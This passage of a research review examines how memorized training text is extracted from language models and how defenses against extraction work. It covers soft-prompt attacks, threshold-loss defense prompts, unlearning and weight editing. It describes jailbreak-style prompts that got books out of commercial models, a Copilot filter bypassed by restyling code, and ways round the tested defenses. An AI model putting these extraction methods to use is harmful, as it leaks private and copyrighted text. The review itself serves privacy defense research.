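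Such an experiment is feasible because the Pile has a held-out portion, which Ozdayi and colleagues used to measure perplexity. For Pythia, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) compared 10,000 Enron emails from the training data with 2,000 emails from another collection, after removing news digests that the model had probably seen elsewhere.

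The benchmark would be a poor basis for the comparison because its passages had to be extractable with some prefix, and unseen text could meet that condition only if it were easy to guess. A fair test would use randomly chosen passages from both the training data and unseen text. It would need many passages, since the code experiment suggests a gain of only about one point on such text.

Even then, recall and guessing may be hard to separate. A prompt that slightly improved ordinary prediction could help the model avoid the single wrong token that often makes greedy decoding diverge from the memorized text, and the model could then produce the rest from memory. The same improvement would almost never produce a full match on unseen text, because the model has not memorized the rest. Comparing the loss per token on unseen text with and without the prompt would help detect this effect.

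### Measuring and extracting memorized text in newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2021 to 2023. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists one more soft-prompt attack, ProPILE (2023), which targets personal information. It remains unclear how effective trained prompts are on current open-weight models. An attacker would have to train a new prompt for each model, and Yang and colleagues leave the question of whether a prompt can transfer between models to future work.

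Recent work on memorization in open-weight models often calculates the probability of a known passage directly. This requires no training and detects text that an attack would miss. For a developer who wants to know what a model has memorized, it is more direct than training an attack prompt. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, using a threshold they set with a newer book by the same author. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

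Commercial models accept only text, so soft prompts cannot be used on them. Researchers have instead used text prompts that get around a model's safeguards or make it drift from its instructions. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered varying amounts of book text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3.

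## How a trained prompt lowers extraction, and what it costs

The company that runs a commercial model can add trained vectors to users' input, which users cannot do themselves. In the defense proposed by Ozdayi and colleagues, the company puts a prompt made of these vectors in front of every query. On the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, this prompt cut the exact extraction rate to 1.0% but raised perplexity on ordinary text by 16.9%.

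### Holding the loss at a threshold

The defense prompt has only one row, because longer prompts worked no better. Training uses the suffix-only loss, as for the attack, but aims for a chosen value, the threshold θ, instead of the lowest loss possible. When the loss L is above θ, the program adjusts the prompt to lower it (gradient descent). When L is below θ, the program adjusts the prompt to raise it (gradient ascent). This amounts to minimizing

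|L − θ|

The models already predict these suffixes well, so training has to raise the loss to θ. It stops once the average loss over a full pass through the passages reaches θ. That took two or three passes, or about 0.02 hours (72 seconds), compared with 0.9 hours for an attack prompt on the same machine. Without a threshold, training could keep raising the loss indefinitely, and the prompt could end up ruining the model's answers to every query.

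One source of the idea is *RelaxLoss* (Chen, Yu and Fritz, 2022), a method for training classifiers so that an attacker cannot tell which records were in the training data. An unusually low loss on a record suggests that the model trained on it, so RelaxLoss keeps the average training loss near a target above zero, using gradient ascent whenever the loss falls too low. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, had already used the same rule to make classifiers more accurate on new data. They called it "flooding" and wrote the modified loss as |L − b| + b, where b is the flood level. Both methods apply the rule to a model's weights during training, whereas Ozdayi and colleagues, who cite RelaxLoss but not flooding, apply it to a prompt for a finished model.

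Ishida and colleagues note that a model held at a positive loss can still get every training example right if that loss is low enough. Extraction can likewise remain complete. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 61%, its loss would be 0.5 per token, and greedy decoding would still reproduce every suffix. Reaching a given θ therefore doesn't guarantee any particular extraction rate, so the owner has to measure the rate for each value tried.

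Ozdayi and colleagues started with θ slightly above the model's loss without a prompt and raised it in steps of 0.25. The right range depends on the model, because larger models predict the benchmark suffixes much better. Wang, Bao and colleagues measured average losses without a prompt of 0.95 for the 125-million-parameter model and 0.20 for the 1.3-billion-parameter one. A threshold of 1 would barely affect the smaller model, but it is about five times the larger model's normal loss. By these measurements, the three thresholds tested on each model raise its loss by about 0.3, 0.55 and 0.8, so results at corresponding thresholds are roughly comparable between the two models.

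### The trade-off between extraction and text prediction

The table gives the full results, with prefixes and suffixes of 50 tokens. Perplexity is measured on 1,000 sequences from the part of the Pile that the models did not train on. The GPT-2 models in the table have no defense.

| Model | θ | Exact extraction rate | Relative change | Fractional extraction rate | Perplexity | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
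| GPT-Neo 125M | none | 16.9% | | 35.0% | 15.71 | |
| | 1.25 | 3.1% | −82% | 19.2% | 16.60 | +5.7% |
| | 1.5 | 0.6% | −96% | 12.3% | 17.50 | +11.4% |
| | 1.75 | 0.1% | −99.4% | 8.7% | 19.69 | +25.3% |
| GPT-2 124M | none | 0.4% | | 9.9% | 30.32 | |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | none | 45.0% | | 63.4% | 9.21 | |
| | 0.5 | 10.8% | −76% | 31.6% | 9.76 | +5.9% |
| | 0.75 | 2.2% | −95% | 17.1% | 10.27 | +11.4% |
| | 1 | 1.0% | −97.7% | 12.8% | 10.78 | +16.9% |
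| GPT-2 1.5B | none | 1.9% | | 16.6% | 17.16 | |

The first step brings most of the benefit. On the larger model, it lowers extraction by 34.2 percentage points and raises perplexity by 5.9%. Going from θ = 0.75 to θ = 1 lowers extraction by only another 1.2 points and raises perplexity by about as much as the first step did. A model owner with no special reason to worry about the last few passages might reasonably stop at 0.75.

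The trained prompt raises the loss on memorized text much more than on ordinary text. On the larger model at θ = 1, it raises the loss on memorized suffixes by about 0.8 per token, but the loss on ordinary Pile text (the logarithm of the perplexity) by only 0.16. The ratio is about five to one at every setting except the strongest one for the smaller model, where it is about 3.5 to one. The prompt also works on passages outside its training set, which suggests that it interferes with something common to the recitation of many texts.

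The fractional extraction rate falls less than the exact rate does. On the larger model, it falls by 80%. Some tokens are easy to guess from grammar or from the format of the text, and no defense could stop the model from guessing them without making it useless. GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile, still gets 16.6% of the tokens right.

### What the comparison with GPT-2 shows

Ozdayi and colleagues reason that a defense is worthwhile if the defended model leaks less than a similarly sized model that never trained on the data, and still predicts text better. Both GPT-Neo models meet this standard only at their highest thresholds. At θ = 0.75, the larger model still reproduces slightly more suffixes than GPT-2.

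The defended model completes 1.0% of the passages, against 1.9% for GPT-2. A model that had never seen the passages should complete about as many as GPT-2, or a few more if it is better at predicting this kind of text. The prompt therefore seems to do more than cancel the effect of memorization, and probably also steers the model away from some continuations it could have guessed.

The perplexity comparison is a much weaker test, because the test text comes from the Pile, which favors models trained on it, such as GPT-Neo. The undefended 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo has a perplexity of 15.71, lower than the 17.16 of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. A defended GPT-Neo could therefore lose a great deal of quality and still have a lower perplexity than GPT-2.

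Judged on perplexity and extraction rate, a model owner worried about leakage does better to defend a large model than to switch to a small one. The larger GPT-Neo model with the defense at θ = 1 has a perplexity of 10.78 and an extraction rate of 1.0%, while the smaller one without a defense has a perplexity of 15.71 and an extraction rate of 16.9%.

### Attacks that the defense did not face

Ozdayi and colleagues tested the defense only against the baseline attack, which uses a plain 50-token prefix and greedy decoding. They did not test it against their own attack prompt, because they assumed a black-box attacker.

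This is a fair assumption, but the test would still have been useful. Anything an attacker can type is a special case of a soft prompt, so training an attack prompt placed between the defense prompt and the prefix would roughly show the most that any added text of the same length could achieve. If that attack failed, the owner could be fairly confident that typed text would fail too. A success would be harder to interpret, because there might be no typed text with the same effect.

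The test also left out several things a black-box attacker can do. The simplest is to send a longer prefix, which sharply raises extraction on undefended models. This might also weaken the defense, because a single vector may have less influence when more text follows it. An attacker can also sample many times, or use beam search if the API returns token probabilities. A defense that mostly makes the model get single tokens wrong would look strong against greedy decoding, but repeated sampling could still recover the text.

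The average loss is not enough to tell how often this happens. Without a defense, the larger model's average loss of 0.20 per token adds up to about 10 over a suffix, or a probability of about one in 24,000. Yet greedy decoding recovers nearly half of the suffixes, so a minority of badly predicted passages must account for most of the average. A defense can also reach its threshold by making some passages very unlikely while others stay easy to extract. Chen and colleagues found that gradient ascent spreads losses out in this way, since examples with a high loss tend to gain more. That helps hide who was in the training data, but it could leave the best-memorized passages open to extraction. Reporting the probability of each test suffix with the defense in place would show whether those passages are still exposed.

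Chen and colleagues also tested RelaxLoss against attackers who know about the defense and adapt to it. They trained seven classifiers with RelaxLoss and recorded the highest accuracy of any attack at membership inference, which means telling training records from others. Ordinary attacks did no better than about 50%, which is chance, on any of the seven. Adapted attacks reached between 54% and 58% on five classifiers, 68% on the sixth and 84% on the last. Without the defense, attacks on that last classifier reached 97.5%, so adapting to RelaxLoss removed most of its apparent benefit there. Membership inference is a different problem from extraction, but this result is a good reason to test Ozdayi's defense against attackers who know about it.

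The defense doesn't work against anyone who has the model's weights, whether the model is open-weight or stolen, because the memorized text is still in the model and the attacker can leave out the prompt. But because the defense doesn't change the weights, the model's owner can change θ or remove the defense within minutes.

Later work has done little to fill these gaps. Wang, Bao and colleagues reran the attack but not the defense. Yang and colleagues also compared only attacks, and the defense they tested was a different one.

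### Near-copies

Both of Ozdayi's measures can miss text that is almost identical to the original, because one extra word near the start shifts all the later tokens out of position.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) that models produce such near-copies when a defense blocks only exact ones. They built a filter that checks each new token during generation. If the token would complete a ten-token run common in the Pile, the filter removes it and the model has to generate another. On GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, the filter made outputs much less similar to the training text on average. But in some cases the model changed only about one token in ten, by misspelling a word, altering the spacing or writing "&" for "and", and then continued with the memorized passage.

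Users can produce the same effect deliberately. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has an option to block suggestions that match public code. With it on, Copilot did not complete a well-known function from the video game *Quake*. But when Ippolito and colleagues put a comment sign at the start of each line, or changed the variable names to French, it wrote out the function in the new style. They attribute this to the model's ability to follow a style while reproducing memorized text, so the problem may be greater for today's models than for GPT-Neo.

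Counting only exact copies can also understate memorization when no defense is used. Ippolito and colleagues counted a suffix as approximately memorized if its BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share, was above 0.75. In the worst case, they found twice as many memorized suffixes this way as with exact matching. They warn that the cutoff is rough and can produce both false positives and false negatives.

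A defense prompt is probably less prone to this problem than a filter. A filter blocks particular outputs without changing the model's token probabilities, whereas the prompt makes the correct next token less likely even when the text so far is a perfect copy. After a small deviation from the original, the model should therefore be less likely to return to it. Ozdayi and colleagues did not examine the text that the defended model produced, so this remains a guess, but it would be easy to check by scoring the outputs with BLEU or edit distance.

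### Measuring the cost

Ozdayi and colleagues measured quality only by perplexity, and acknowledge that accuracy on practical tasks would be useful to add. It is hard to tell from a 16.9% rise in perplexity how much worse a model's answers would be. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, also used gradient ascent, but on the model's weights. They found that perplexity rose while average accuracy on nine multiple-choice and similar tests hardly changed on the larger models, and they suspect that ascent flattens the model's probabilities without changing which token is most likely. If a defense prompt has the same effect, perplexity overstates the harm to tasks that depend only on the most likely token.

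The loss in performance could be larger for open-ended writing. Jang and colleagues found that the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo kept its test accuracy after the treatment but scored about a quarter lower on dialogue. The defense may also block recitation that users want. For example, the benchmark includes software licenses, and the training rule treats them the same as private emails.

### Changing the weights instead

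To keep training data protected after a model is released, its owner has to change the model itself. Jang and colleagues did this on GPT-Neo with passages from the same benchmark. Their method, knowledge unlearning, adjusts the weights to raise the loss on every token of a passage the model should forget. They stop when the passages are no easier to extract than text the model has never seen, rather than when the loss reaches a threshold.

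They judge this by two measures. For the first, they give the model prefixes of many lengths and record what share of the ten-token runs in its output also appear in the true continuation. The second is the share of tokens that the model ranks first given the correct preceding text. The table shows the ten-token measure and the effect on quality when they removed 32 passages at once, averaged over five random choices of passages.

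| Model | Ten-token overlap | Average accuracy on nine tests | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 30.9% → 1.0% | 43.4% → 39.9% | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 67.6% → 1.9% | 49.8% → 49.7% | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 70.4% → 1.6% | 52.3% → 51.9% | 11.5 → 11.1 |

Unlearning lowered the dialogue score of the smallest of these models by more than 70%. The survey *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) describes the loss of performance as minimal or negligible, which is accurate for the largest model but not for the smallest.

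The number of passages removed at once also matters. When Jang and colleagues removed 128 together from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy fell to between 39.7% and 48.0% in the five runs. Removing the same 128 in four successive groups of 32 caused almost no loss of accuracy. Even so, 128 passages is a small number compared with what a model memorizes.

Unlearning requires a list of passages to remove, which is its main practical difference from a defense prompt. It suits a person who asks a company to delete their data. Ozdayi's defense needs only a sample of memorized text and reduces extraction of passages that the owner never identified. Unlearning may also generalize, since later groups took only one or two rounds to forget, but Jang and colleagues did not investigate this. They varied the prefix length, which Ozdayi and colleagues did not do for their defense, but also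 relied on greedy decoding and did not try trained prompts.

Jang and colleagues also tested differentially private decoding, a defense that doesn't change the model's weights. It makes every prediction less certain by mixing the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over all tokens. This reduced the ten-token overlap on the 1.3-billion-parameter model to zero, but the dialogue score fell from 11.5 to 7.1. Ozdayi and colleagues suggest combining this kind of decoding with their prompt, which they hope will give a better trade-off than either method alone.

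Yang and colleagues tested a third approach, and they tested it against attack prompts. They adapted Rank-One Model Editing, a technique for changing a specific association in a model's weights, to make the first token of a memorized suffix less likely. The idea is that one early error usually sends the rest of the output off course. On 1,000 test passages, CoSPED's exact extraction rate on GPT-Neo 1.3B fell from 63.9% to 0%, and Ethicist's fell from 61.2% to 0%. Even the share of outputs with the first five tokens correct dropped from 85.2% to 1.6% for CoSPED. (The paper's abstract gives 1.6% as the extraction rate after the defense, but that is this five-token figure.)

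The loss in performance depends on when the editing stops. Yang and colleagues measured it with LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Accuracy fell from 27.7% to 26.0% with the setting they chose, and to 12.5% with about three times as many rounds of editing. Jang and colleagues report 57.4% on LAMBADA for the same unedited model, so the two groups must have scored the test differently, and their results on it are not comparable.

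Yang and colleagues do not say which passages they edited. If they edited the 1,000 test passages, the result shows that the method can suppress known text, as unlearning does, but is little evidence about the rest of what the model has memorized. If they edited other passages, the effect is far more general and more surprising. They also do not say whether they trained new attack prompts after the edit, which someone with the edited weights could do. A prompt trained on the original model is a weak test of the edited one.

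Because the defense edits only the first token, an attacker might get around it by adding each of the most likely first tokens to the prefix in turn and letting the model continue. One of these attempts could recover the whole suffix if the edit did not affect the model's memorization of the remaining 49 tokens.
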